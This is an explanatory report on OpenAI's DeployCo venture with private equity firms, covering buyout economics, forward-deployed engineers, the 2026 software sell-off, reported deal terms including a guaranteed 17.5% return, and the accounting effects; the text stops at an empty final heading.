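# OpenAI's enterprise AI venture with private equity firms

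## OpenAI and private equity at the start of 2026

The OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, installs OpenAI's AI products inside other companies. OpenAI announced it on 11 May 2026 with more than $4 billion of initial investment. DeployCo grew out of talks between OpenAI and several private equity firms, which buy companies, improve them and sell them. The contracts are not public, and much of what outsiders know about the terms comes from reporters' unnamed sources.

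OpenAI wanted more large business customers, and private equity firms own many businesses. The firms had their own reason to talk with OpenAI because they had invested heavily in software companies, and early in 2026 investors began to fear that AI would make those companies' products unnecessary.

### How a buyout firm works

A private equity firm, or buyout firm, raises a fund mostly from pension funds, insurers and similar institutions. These investors, called limited partners, supply the cash but take no part in running the fund. The firm uses the money to buy companies (its portfolio companies) and tries to make them more valuable. After some years it sells them to another business, to another buyout firm or on the stock market. Limited partners get most of their money back only at this sale, known as the exit.

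Private equity funds rely heavily on debt to increase their returns. Suppose a fund buys a company for $1 billion, using $400 million of its own money and $600 million of loans that the company must repay. If the company later sells for $1.3 billion and still owes the $600 million, the fund keeps $700 million, a 75% gain before interest and fees on a 30% rise in the company's value. If the value fell by 30% instead, the fund would be left with $100 million of its $400 million.

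At the start of 2026 the industry had plenty to spend. Bain & Company's *Global Private Equity Report 2026* (2026) put the money that funds had raised but not yet invested at $1.3 trillion, most of it in funds from 2022 and 2023, and described considerable pressure to use it. (Bain & Company is a consultancy, separate from Bain Capital, the buyout firm in the OpenAI talks.)

A buyout firm that controls a company appoints most of its board, which hires the chief executive and approves the budget. According to three people cited in Reuters' *OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say* (2026), OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were courting buyout firms because they control companies and influence what those companies spend on software and AI. That influence is limited because each portfolio company is a separate legal entity with its own managers, lenders and existing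 software contracts, and its directors owe duties to that company. An owner can negotiate a group discount and press a chief executive to buy, but some portfolio companies may still decide not to.

Companies also issue different kinds of shares. Holders of common equity, the ordinary kind, divide whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. Holders of preferred equity are paid before them and so carry less risk. If a company's owners and a new investor agree that it is worth $80 million before the investment, that figure is the pre-money valuation. If the investor then puts in $20 million, the post-money valuation is $100 million and the investor owns a fifth of the company.

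If the company does badly and sells for $50 million, an investor with common equity gets a fifth of that, $10 million, and loses half of the original $20 million. With a simple form of preferred equity, the investor first takes back the full $20 million, and the other owners share the remaining $30 million. If the company instead sells for $200 million, the investor can usually convert the preferred shares to common shares and take a fifth, $40 million. Contracts vary widely, and some add a promised yearly return.

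### Engineers inside the customer's organisation

A software company normally writes a program once and sells licences to many customers. Each extra customer costs little to serve and is largely responsible for installing the program. A forward-deployed engineer instead works inside one customer's organisation, often for months, connecting its databases and older systems and building tools that fit how its people work.

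The term "forward-deployed engineer" comes from the military, where a forward-deployed unit is stationed at the front line, away from headquarters (Georgia Southern University, *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?*, 2026). Palantir, an American data-analysis company with many military and intelligence customers, brought the term into software. Georgia Southern University dates the role to around 2009, while Hollands's *Forward-deployed Job Titles* (2026) dates the title to 2011. Hollands considers the title clever rebranding, because integration engineers usually rank low in a software company and Palantir gave them a more impressive name.

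Palantir's pricing is also different. Andrusko (2026), an investor at the venture capital firm a16z, describes fixed fees instead of a price list, and multi-year contracts that depend on results, in *The Palantirization of everything*. Palantir will pay for some of its engineers' time at the start to win a large customer, hoping that software subscriptions will later bring in most of the revenue. This can pay off. Simply Statistics' *Palantir Shows Its Cards* (2020) calculated gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivery) of about 72% for 2018 and 67% for 2019, which are high for a business with so much custom work.

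Andrusko doubts that many others can repeat this. Palantir's engineers assemble each system from a common set of parts. A company that copies only the embedded engineers ends up with thousands of one-off installations that nobody can maintain and the margins of a consultancy. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, thinks the embedded engineer's job is already close to consulting. Based on a Google job advert, Gergely makes an informed guess that the work is roughly a quarter coding, half integration and a quarter meetings.

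Postings for forward-deployed roles between January and August 2026 were up more than 1,000% on the same months of 2025, according to *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026). The median advertised salary for these roles was above $188,000, compared with roughly $145,000 for ordinary software engineers.

### OpenAI's push for business customers

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from NVIDIA and SoftBank (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). The new investment bought about 13% of the company, at a post-money valuation of $840 billion. DeployCo later raised about $4 billion, less than 4% of the February round. Access to buyout firms' companies is therefore a better explanation of why OpenAI went to them than a need for cash, which is a weak one.

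One person told Reuters that business customers accounted for $10 billion of OpenAI's $25 billion annualised revenue at the end of February. (Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.) Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave a similar share in January, about 40%, and expected it to approach 50% by the end of the year, TechInformed reported. But Reuters described Anthropic as widely seen to be ahead among corporate clients.

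OpenAI's main answer was Frontier, launched on 5 February, a platform for building and managing AI agents, which are systems that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks. According to *Introducing OpenAI Frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), the platform connects a company's scattered databases and applications so that agents can draw on the same information as the staff. It also gives agents a place to run code and work with files, and tools to check the quality of their work. Each agent has its own identity and permissions, much like an employee's login. OpenAI opened Frontier only to a limited group at first. Early customers included HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber.

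In the same announcement, OpenAI argued that companies were now held back by how they built and ran agents rather than by the intelligence of its models, and that few had staff who knew how to get past a trial. It therefore offered its own forward-deployed engineers to work beside customers' teams and report back to its researchers. In its main example, agents cut the time needed to find the cause of failed hardware tests from about four hours to a few minutes. OpenAI did not name the customer, and a vendor picks its best case for a launch. The diagnosis also suits a company with models to sell, but it fits what others saw. Axios' *Private equity is partnering with Big AI* described chief executives who regretted the time and money they had lost on failed AI experiments, and whom a licence alone would do little to help.

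On 23 February OpenAI brought in four consultancies to provide more staff, under multi-year agreements described in its *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026). Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and McKinsey would help executives decide where to use agents and how to reorganise work around them. Accenture and Capgemini would also connect Frontier to customers' data and systems. All four agreed to train teams that OpenAI would certify, and to work alongside OpenAI's engineers.

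These firms know the large companies that OpenAI wanted to reach, but all four had earlier deals with OpenAI's rivals, as Quinn pointed out in *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast‑track Enterprise AI*. A consultancy can recommend Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as easily as Frontier, while a deployment business under OpenAI's control could not.

### The fall in software valuations

Frontier came out during a sharp sell-off in software shares. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises*, asked whether a platform that operates Salesforce and Workday might eventually replace them, a question on many investors' minds. Most business software is sold by subscription, often at a price per user, so customers may need fewer subscriptions if one agent can do the work of several users. Customers might also use AI coding tools to write their own programs and stop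 subscribing.

In one day of trading in early February, 138 software and services companies lost a combined $291 billion in market value, according to The Wall Street Journal's *AI Disruption Fears Roil Software Industry, and the Stock Market*. The loss had reached nearly $1 trillion by 6 February, according to *Ripple effects of software rout felt through asset managers* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Financial Express. Edwards (2026) put the loss at $2 trillion in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull*. These totals depend heavily on the companies and starting date chosen, so a percentage is a safer measure. By 14 February, a large exchange-traded fund of software shares was down more than 20% for the year and nearly 30% from its September peak, according to figures in *Software Is Melting Down. Here's Why* (Batra, 2026).

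Buyout firms' share prices fell along with the value of the companies they had bought. TPG, KKR, Blackstone and several similar firms lost between 7% and 14% in the first week of February, before partly recovering. Lenders also suffered. Fortune (2026) reported on 5 February that more than $17.7 billion of loans to American technology companies had dropped to distressed prices in four weeks.

Estimates of the industry's exposure to software depend on the measure. Software made up around 18% of the value of American private equity deals in 2025, according to *Private Equity's Exposure to the Software Reckoning* (Hinds, 2026), a note for the data company PitchBook. In February, the big listed firms put software at between 2% and 7% of the assets they managed, with Apollo lowest and Blackstone and KKR highest (S&P Global, 2026). Both sets of figures can be right, because these firms also manage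 property, infrastructure and loans, which dilute the share, while the PitchBook figure covers only one year's deals. Even a small share can be a large sum. Ares reported about 6% of $622.5 billion, or some $37 billion.

AI was not the only cause of the trouble. In an interview that Apollo (2026) reprinted, David Sambur, the firm's co-head of private equity, also blamed higher interest rates and said the danger had been visible in 2022. Apollo had the least software to defend, so this was easy for him to say. But returns on exits support part of his account, as the firms had paid too much for some technology companies. Technology buyouts from 2020 to 2022 returned a median of 2.1 times the money invested, compared with 2.9 times for those from 2010 to 2019, according to Bain & Company figures in S&P Global (2026).

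Private valuations moved far less than share prices. An MSCI analysis in Wealth Professional's *Triple shock kills private equity's second consecutive revival attempt* found that software holdings in private equity portfolios lost roughly 8% of their stated value in the first quarter of 2026. Those values are estimates that aren't tested until a company is sold, and selling was becoming harder. Private Equity Wire's *Software buyout market slumps to post-pandemic low* (2026) reported that software buyouts fell to about $50 billion in the first five months of 2026, from about $88 billion a year earlier. Owners who could not sell at a good price had good reason to try to improve their companies in the meantime, and AI was the obvious tool. This was also true for owners of companies outside software, many of which, Axios noted, did not know how to use AI.

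### Avanade, an earlier venture of this kind

Axios compared the AI companies' plans with Avanade, which Microsoft formed in 2000 with Andersen Consulting (renamed Accenture in 2001). Microsoft wanted large companies to run on Windows 2000 but had little access to their decision-makers. *Consulting Firms to Promote Windows 2000 Solutions* (Directions on Microsoft, 2000) explained that consultancies had that access. Microsoft (2000) promised $385 million in cash. The partners planned to hire more than 3,000 specialists within two years and to list Avanade on the stock market later.

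The consultancy Accenture soon became Avanade's majority owner. In December 2001 it agreed to buy about 8.3 million of Microsoft's preferred shares in Avanade for $31.35 million, paid in Accenture stock, according to the two companies' *Stock Purchase Agreement* (2001). The deal closed at the end of that month. By September 2006 Accenture held about 75% of Avanade, Microsoft about 20% and employees the rest, according to Avanade's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2006).

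Microsoft gave up majority ownership of Avanade but kept the rights that mattered most to it. It could appoint one director, block the sale of shares to certain competitors and stop Avanade from entering a line of business unrelated to Microsoft technology. Avanade depended heavily on its other parent, which supplied 67% of its revenue in 2006, mostly by hiring it as a subcontractor.

Avanade grew more slowly than its founders had planned, reaching about 3,200 employees only in 2006. By September 2003 it had an accumulated deficit of about $247 million, but it made a profit in each of the next three years, including $46.7 million in the third. Avanade (2010), a release for its tenth anniversary, put annual sales at close to $1 billion. Directions on Microsoft (2002) reported that Microsoft's other consulting partners resented having a well-funded competitor with Microsoft's name behind it.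 BCG, McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini could have the same complaint about OpenAI's own deployment business.

The comparison does not hold for staffing. Andersen Consulting had about 65,000 people, many of whom already did this kind of work, and could lend staff to the new company. Buyout firms bring capital and potential customers but no comparable workforce, so OpenAI's venture would have to hire engineers or buy companies that already employed them.

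## What was reported in March 2026

On 16 March 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was in advanced talks about a joint venture with the private equity firms TPG, Advent International, Bain Capital and Brookfield Asset Management. The firms would invest about $4 billion, and the venture would distribute OpenAI's business products to their portfolio companies and other customers. The week before, The Information, a technology news site, had reported similar talks between Anthropic and other buyout firms.

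### The terms and their sources

Reuters relied on people who knew about the private talks and spoke anonymously. For most claims it gave the number of people behind them.

| What Reuters reported | People cited |
|---|---|
| OpenAI was in advanced talks with the four firms | Four |
| The investors would receive preferred equity | Three |
| The pre-money valuation was about $10 billion | Two |
| The firms would commit about $4 billion, in return for equity stakes and influence over how their portfolio companies used OpenAI's technology | Two |
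| The firms would get early access to OpenAI's business tools and could profit from customers outside their portfolios | Two |
| The venture could help distribute Frontier, OpenAI's agent platform | One |
| TPG would be the anchor investor, and all four firms would have board seats | Number not given |

These groups overlap; for example, the two people who gave the valuation were among the four who described the talks. Reuters did not say whether its sources worked for OpenAI, the buyout firms or their advisers. People on either side might have hoped publicity would attract more investors, so the sources may have made the deal sound as attractive as possible.

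As anchor investor, TPG would commit the most money. Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield would join as co-founding investors. Reuters did not give the size of the board, so it is hard to tell how much power four seats would have carried. The promised influence over portfolio companies is also vague, and could have meant choosing which companies went first or having a say in what the engineers built.

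The sources cautioned that nobody had made a final decision and that the plans could change. OpenAI, TPG, Advent and Brookfield declined to comment, and Bain Capital did not respond.

Reuters gave no ownership split, but based on its figures, a $4 billion investment at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion would give the investors about 29% of the venture ($4 billion of $14 billion). This assumes that all the money went into new shares and that each preferred share counted the same as a common one.

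The $10 billion valuation, a little over 1% of OpenAI's own $840 billion, is harder to explain because the venture did not exist yet and Reuters mentioned no customers or revenue for it. The figure presumably reflected what the parties thought the venture could earn from OpenAI's technology, engineers and name.

### What Bloomberg, Axios and OpenAI added

Bloomberg (2026) published a report on the same day and credited Reuters with the first report. Its sources gave the same valuation and $4 billion figure. It named TPG, Brookfield and Bain Capital but not Advent, although its wording did not rule out other firms. The match between the two reports makes the figures more believable, but the same people may have spoken to both news agencies.

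On 17 March, a source told Axios that the business would probably be a majority-owned subsidiary of OpenAI. The buyout firms would be minority investors and its first customers, and forward-deployed engineers would advise companies and build systems for them.

A majority owner can normally outvote everyone else unless the contract gives the minority a veto, whereas partners in a joint venture of equals have to agree on important decisions. Only one person made the claim that OpenAI would keep majority control, but it fits the 29% stake calculated above. OpenAI did keep majority control when it launched DeployCo in May, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026).

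Axios could not establish whether the deal would be exclusive, but thought it unlikely. An exclusive deal would prevent a firm that invested with OpenAI from also putting Anthropic's products into its portfolio companies.

OpenAI confirmed part of the plan. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told Reuters by email that the company was "building a deployment arm" to work directly with businesses and partners. She promised more information once the details were final, but named no investors and gave no figures.

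Simo wrote on X that companies were in a hurry to deploy AI and that demand for Frontier Alliances, the programme with the four consultancies, was more than OpenAI could handle, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Courts Private-Equity Firms, Ads Showing Initial Intent*. She said the new arm would place forward-deployed engineers inside companies, and that OpenAI had been working on it with investors and alliance partners since December 2025.

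If that date is right, the project began before the February sell-off in software shares, though the sell-off may have made buyout firms more interested.

On 3 April, Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported on a staff memo in which Simo announced that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, would move to special projects, including a potential joint venture with private equity firms. Lightcap would report directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The word "potential" suggests that the parties had not yet signed an agreement.

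### Why OpenAI wanted to sell through owners

Business software suppliers usually have to win large customers one at a time, each with its own budget, security checks and existing contracts. Axios argued that OpenAI could move much faster by partnering with buyout firms than by approaching each of their portfolio companies separately.

Khaleej Times' *OpenAI sweetens private equity pitch amid enterprise turf war with Anthropic* (2026) reported that the firms could help OpenAI reach potentially hundreds of companies. In May, OpenAI said DeployCo's investment and consulting partners sponsored more than 2,000 businesses, but by then the partners were a wider group than the four firms in the March talks.

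After the introduction, an owner can also check progress at board meetings and recommend a system that worked at one company to the others. OpenAI made a similar point in May, when it said the private equity firms' experience in changing how companies operate complemented its own technical skills. Axios added that the venture could use the portfolio companies as a test ground before selling to businesses with other owners.

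A success at one company may be difficult to repeat at another, though. A hospital group and a freight company can have the same owner but almost no software or working methods in common. If the engineers have to start again at each company, access to many portfolio companies saves selling time but little engineering time.

Shares in the venture would give the buyout firms a reason to make the effort. A firm that only negotiated a discount on licences would gain if its companies performed better, while one with a stake would also gain from the venture's sales to other customers. This could create a conflict of interest. If Claude suited a portfolio company better, its directors ought to choose Claude, but its owner might earn more if they chose OpenAI.

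OpenAI could also expect customers to stay once it had installed a system. Matt Kropp, of BCG's AI unit, told reporters there was a "big race to lock in" business users. He said switching to a competitor becomes much harder once a company has built a customised model into its systems.

Suppose engineers install an agent to handle an insurer's claims. They connect it to the claims database, write its instructions, set its permissions and test it on old cases. Staff then learn which mistakes to look for. A rival's model might be just as good, but it would make different mistakes, so the insurer would have to redo much of the testing and some of the staff training. A company that has only bought chatbot subscriptions can switch providers much more easily.

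Kropp had a commercial interest in the argument, because BCG sells this kind of work and is one of OpenAI's Frontier Alliances partners. The argument is still plausible and describes a real risk for customers. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, warned that a company that commits too early to one AI provider may have the wrong platform six months or a year later.

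AI may also make it easier to switch models. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. Such a company could use the same tools to reconnect its systems to another model, though it would still have to test the result.

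Lock-in made Anthropic's lead among business customers more serious for OpenAI. If customers rarely switch, each company that installs Claude first is expensive to win back. OpenAI reported more than 9 million paying business users in its February funding announcement, but many of them could leave easily if they used ChatGPT only as a general assistant. At the end of March, OpenAI (2026) said demand was moving quickly from access to models towards systems that change how businesses operate. Anthropic was pursuing the same customers through its own talks with buyout firms, so OpenAI risked losing them if it waited.

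Khaleej Times' sources gave two further motives, moving the cost of engineers off OpenAI's own accounts and preparing for a stock-market listing.

### Whether companies use the AI they buy

OpenAI's case for a deployment business depends on the claim that many of its customers have AI but have not gotten much out of it. The best survey evidence from around the time of the talks supports at least the part about not getting much out of it.

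Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of firms used AI, but roughly nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), the survey took place between November 2025 and January 2026, and the share reporting no effect on productivity was 89%. If that figure includes the 31% of firms that did not use AI, then about 84% of firms using AI saw no effect on productivity. The executives predicted an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

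The survey's main weakness is that executives were judging their own firms. In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) suggested that senior leaders may feel pressure to report using AI. Allen compared the survey's American results, in which 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI, with a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used it. Most of the difference probably comes from company size. The first figure gives more weight to large employers, while the second counts every firm equally, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Buyout firms rarely own businesses that small, so the executives' survey is probably the better guide to their portfolios.

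Companies that say they use AI may also use it very little. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, 57% of the firms that used AI had it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. Some of the executives who saw no effect may have been describing companies that had barely begun, rather than companies that had tried something ambitious and failed.

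A few months later, there was still a gap between AI use and profit. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries from 4 May to 8 June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI, and 80% thought it had made them personally more productive. But only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. McKinsey has an interest in this result because it sells help with AI and is another of OpenAI's partners. Respondents were also answering for their whole organisation, and few employees can know how much of its profit comes from AI.

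The better-known claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail, from a 2025 report by MIT's Project NANDA, deserves less weight. According to Virtualization Review (2025), the report drew on a review of more than 300 public AI projects, 52 interviews and 153 survey responses from leaders at four conferences. That is a small and unrepresentative basis for such a precise failure rate. Fortune (2025) also noted that NANDA develops technology for AI agents and might benefit if companies believed that current methods did not work, though it found no sign that NANDA had skewed the results.

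Surveys also depend on what people remember and choose to report. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using OpenAI's own records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version it sells to organisations. The amount of text the product generated grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that were already customers in June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold, which accounts for about half of the total growth.

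So these customers were using the product. But OpenAI employed three of the five researchers and paid the other two as contractors. More text also does not necessarily mean more value, because newer models may write longer answers. Nearly all of the text came from ChatGPT and similar tools rather than agents, which is consistent with OpenAI's view that employees had taken up AI faster than companies had reorganised their work around it.

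Chatterji and colleagues cautioned that their results on company size do not extend to small and medium-sized private businesses, which make up much of what buyout firms own. Among listed American companies, the typical customer had revenue of about $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for non-customers.

Surveys and usage records cannot show why companies get so little from AI. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) describes an experiment that tested one explanation, that companies do not know where in their business to use it. The researchers gave 515 fast-growing startups access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended general workshops on entrepreneurship.

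The startups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and they earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the other group. Since both groups had the same tools and training, the difference came from knowing where to apply them.

This is the strongest evidence for OpenAI's diagnosis, but startups are a poor model for a typical portfolio company. They have few old systems to connect and few established routines to change. Their revenue can also double from a very low base, and one startup in the ten-week programme went from nothing to $40,000. The revenue gains were largest among the highest-earning tenth of startups, so the average is a weak guide to how an ordinary participant did.

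The experiment also gives companies a reason to hesitate before paying for embedded engineers. Its successful treatment was a set of case studies, which cost far less than a team of engineers on site. A buyout firm could circulate case studies among its companies without investing in OpenAI's venture. An older company would probably still need engineers to connect its databases and replace old processes, but it might need them for fewer projects once it knew which were worthwhile.

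Rob Hornby, co-chief executive of the consultancy AlixPartners, described companies that stop AI projects because they fear liability (Peck, 2026, *AI's anti-change agents*). A bank, for example, may worry that it will have to pay if a rogue agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer does not want. An engineer can restrict what the agent can do, but the bank's lawyers and managers still have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

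## The guaranteed 17.5% return

On 23 March, a week after news of the talks came out, Reuters reported, citing sources, that OpenAI was promising buyout firms a minimum return of 17.5% on their investment in the proposed venture. The offer was unusual because people who buy shares in a new company normally accept that they may lose everything, and the company's founder rarely protects them against that loss.

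### How the reports describe the promise

The 17.5% figure comes from two people cited in a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times. The offer also protected investors against losses and gave them seniority, meaning they would get their money before the venture's other partners. Reuters called the return significantly higher than that of typical preferred instruments but did not say whether it was a yearly rate.

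The Financial Times gave more detail in April, in a report summarised by Quartz and The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo*. According to the report, OpenAI guaranteed a return of 17.5% a year for five years. OpenAI would also commit $500 million of its own money at the start and could choose to add $1 billion later.

On 5 May, Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* described the promise differently. Investors could leave after five years with a "17.5% gain" guaranteed by OpenAI, and their profits were capped at a level Axios had not yet learned. Taken literally, this is a total gain of 17.5% over five years. Six days later, Axios wrote of a "guaranteed minimum 17.5% return", which fits either reading.

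Nobody who has seen the contract has publicly confirmed or denied that the return is guaranteed. OpenAI (2026) did not mention a guarantee when it announced DeployCo. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) gave an annual rate and credited Reuters, but Reuters had covered the Financial Times story in April and may have been repeating it.

Still, the 17.5% is much more likely to be an annual return. A single gain of 17.5% over five years works out to about 3.3% a year, which Reuters' sources are unlikely to have called high for preferred equity. The Financial Times also explicitly described the rate as yearly, while Axios' wording could easily be shorthand.

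The annual rate still leaves some terms unclear. The return might compound, or it might be a flat 17.5% of the original investment each year. OpenAI or DeployCo might pay it every year or only at the end. The smaller investors may not have the same terms as TPG.

### What the promise could cost

In the simplest case, the investors pay in the whole $4 billion on the first day, receive nothing for five years and then take everything out. If the return compounds yearly, they are due $4 billion × 1.175⁵, or $8.96 billion. If it is simple interest, they are due $4 billion plus $700 million a year, or $7.5 billion. If it is a single gain, they are due $4.7 billion.

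How much of this OpenAI would have to cover depends on what the investors' 28.6% stake in DeployCo is worth by then. The table shows how much DeployCo would have to be worth for that stake to be worth the promised sum, and how large the shortfall would be if DeployCo's value had not grown.

| Meaning of "17.5%" | Due after five years | Equivalent yearly return | DeployCo value at which the stake covers it | Missing if DeployCo is still worth $14 billion |
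|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, compounded | $8.96 billion | 17.5% | $31.4 billion | $4.96 billion |
| Yearly, simple | $7.5 billion | 13.4% | $26.3 billion | $3.5 billion |
| One gain over five years | $4.7 billion | 3.3% | $16.5 billion | $0.7 billion |

In the compounded case, DeployCo's value has to rise by 17.5% a year, from $14 billion to $31.4 billion. That is a demanding target for a business that will depend heavily on engineers' time, though OpenAI's valuation has grown faster.

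The investors' seniority makes it less likely that OpenAI has to pay them in cash, but OpenAI would still bear the cost through its stake in DeployCo. If the investors can collect what they are due from the whole of DeployCo before OpenAI gets anything for its shares, a DeployCo worth $8.96 billion would be enough to pay them in full. OpenAI would owe them no cash, but its majority stake would be worthless. If DeployCo were worth $14 billion, the investors would take $8.96 billion and leave OpenAI about $5 billion, half of what its stake would otherwise be worth.

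The sums can be smaller if the money arrives in instalments. According to The Next Web's May article, the investors would put in roughly $4 billion over the five years. If they paid $800 million at the start of each year and all left at the end of the fifth, they would be due about $6.7 billion with compounding or $6.1 billion with simple interest. For their stake to cover those amounts, DeployCo would need to be worth about $23.3 billion or $21.4 billion, respectively. If the 17.5% were a single gain instead of an annual one, they would still be due $4.7 billion. If each instalment had its own five-year term, the total would be the same as in the table, but OpenAI would have more time to raise the money.

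The actual annual return probably lies between these cases. OpenAI said DeployCo would use its initial investment to expand and buy other firms, and acquisitions require cash early.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's $500 million is part of the $4 billion. On an earnings call in August, TPG (2026) said it had committed more than $4 billion "together with OpenAI" and other investment firms. If that total includes OpenAI's share, the outsiders put in about $3.5 billion, and the amount they are promised, with compounding, falls to about $7.8 billion. If OpenAI's $500 million was additional and bought new shares at the same price, the outsiders would own 27.6% of DeployCo, and it would have to be worth about $32.5 billion to cover their return. OpenAI's option to buy another $1 billion of shares could shrink their stake further.

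The Next Web put OpenAI's exposure at up to $700 million a year, which is correct if the return is simple interest on $4 billion. If it compounds, the return for the fifth year alone would be about $1.3 billion. Neither figure includes the original $4 billion, which OpenAI might also have to cover if DeployCo failed.

### Why the investment resembles a loan

DeployCo's investors are somewhere between ordinary shareholders, who can lose everything or make many times their original investment, and lenders, who expect a fixed sum. The guarantee sets a minimum return, and the return cap sets a maximum. The closer the cap is to 17.5%, the more the investment is like a loan.

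Suppose, for illustration, that the cap were 25% a year. After five years the investors could take out at most $12.2 billion. If DeployCo were worth less than $31.4 billion, they would get the guaranteed $8.96 billion. If it were worth more than $42.7 billion, they would get the maximum. Their payment would depend on DeployCo's value only if that value fell between those two figures.

OpenAI gets the cap in return for the guarantee. If DeployCo were worth $100 billion, an ordinary 28.6% stake would be worth $28.6 billion, but with the illustrative cap, OpenAI would keep $16.4 billion of that. A spectacular success would therefore give the investors less than a traditional structure would have allowed. The Next Web argued the opposite in May, though its comparison of the investment with a credit fund was better.

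TPG's account also suggests that the investment is something between debt and equity. The firm invested through three of its strategies, including one called Hybrid Solutions, and investors generally use "hybrid" for money with features of both. Todd Sisitsky, TPG's president, told analysts in August that the firm was excited about the investment "on its own merits" and about its structure, which he did not describe.

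The buyout firms had good reason to want more than ordinary shares. They and the other outside investors would supply nearly nine-tenths of the $4.5 billion in cash that the Financial Times described, in return for less than a third of the company. If DeployCo had shut down on its first day and divided that cash according to ownership, the outside investors would have got back about $1.3 billion. Seniority and the guaranteed return protect them against paying too much for a company with no history.

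For the same reason, DeployCo's $14 billion valuation is probably higher than what the business was worth. Investors agreed to that price for shares that came with a guarantee, and they would presumably have paid less without it.

Preferred equity usually has to offer a higher return than a loan to the same company, because lenders are repaid first if the money runs short. The returns on TPG's lending funds are therefore a rough starting point for judging whether 17.5% is high, although these funds lend to other kinds of company. A TPG fund that lends to smaller mid-sized businesses returned 9.9% after fees over the past year, about 4.2 percentage points more than the market for leveraged loans (loans to companies that already have a lot of debt). TPG's first asset-based credit fund, which lends against pools of assets such as mortgages or equipment, has returned 12% a year since it began.

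An annual return of 17.5% is well above both, even after the fees that a buyout firm's own investors would pay on it. Some funds have earned more, but without a guarantee. TPG's third Credit Solutions fund, which finances companies with difficult debts, has earned nearly 40% a year.

### Whether the costs leave OpenAI's accounts

Forward-deployed engineers are expensive, and OpenAI has to pay them long before a customer becomes profitable. Two people told Reuters that a joint venture could absorb these early costs, easing the pressure on OpenAI before a stock-market listing. They said it would also allow clearer segment reporting, where a company publishes separate results for each main business.

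The first of these claims conflicts with an accounting rule. Under American standards, a company that controls another must normally consolidate it, adding all of the other company's revenue, costs, assets and debts to its own, even if outsiders hold some of the shares. OpenAI describes DeployCo as "majority-owned and controlled" by OpenAI, so it should have to consolidate DeployCo.

Suppose DeployCo earns $600 million from customers in one year and spends $1 billion, mostly on engineers. OpenAI's accounts would include all of that revenue and spending, and therefore the whole $400 million loss. A separate line further down would show the outside investors' share of the loss. If they were ordinary shareholders with 28.6%, their share would be about $114 million. But investors with a guaranteed return do not really bear losses, and when a contract entitles owners to something different from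 their percentage of shares, accountants generally follow the contract. OpenAI's own shareholders might therefore have to bear nearly the whole $400 million.

If OpenAI held only a minority stake in DeployCo and did not control it, it would normally report just its share of the profit or loss on a single line, and the engineers' salaries would stay out of its costs. But the guarantee could force OpenAI to consolidate DeployCo. Consolidation also depends on who makes a company's main decisions and who absorbs its losses, so a parent that promises to cover the losses may have to consolidate a company even if it has less than half the votes.

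The investors' right to exit also affects the accounting. If holders can force a listed company or its subsidiary to buy back their shares, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, requires the company to report those shares in a separate category between debt and equity. If the company must buy the shares back on a fixed date whatever happens, they count as debt. Axios wrote that the backers "are allowed to exit", which suggests that the separate category would apply.

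In many such cases, the company must also raise the recorded value of the shares each year towards the sum it will owe, which reduces the earnings left for its ordinary shareholders. The treatment here would depend on details that are not public, such as whether the investors would sell their shares to DeployCo or to OpenAI, and whether the guarantee is a separate contract. The Next Web expected accounting and securities regulators to take an interest in an arrangement so similar to debt.

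So the venture can do little to hide the cost of engineers from anyone who reads OpenAI's accounts. It does help with cash, because DeployCo can pay its staff without asking OpenAI for money while the $4 billion lasts. At $1 billion of spending and $600 million of revenue a year, the money would last ten years. With faster hiring and a few acquisitions, it could run out much sooner.

Segment reporting is a more convincing motive. Companies generally divide their results the way their top managers review the business, so OpenAI could report DeployCo separately if it runs the unit separately. OpenAI has called DeployCo a "standalone business unit". Investors usually pay more for a software company's revenue than for a consultancy's. Separate figures wouldn't change OpenAI's total profit or loss, but they would let investors see its software margins without the engineers' salaries.

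### A need for cash or a price for customers

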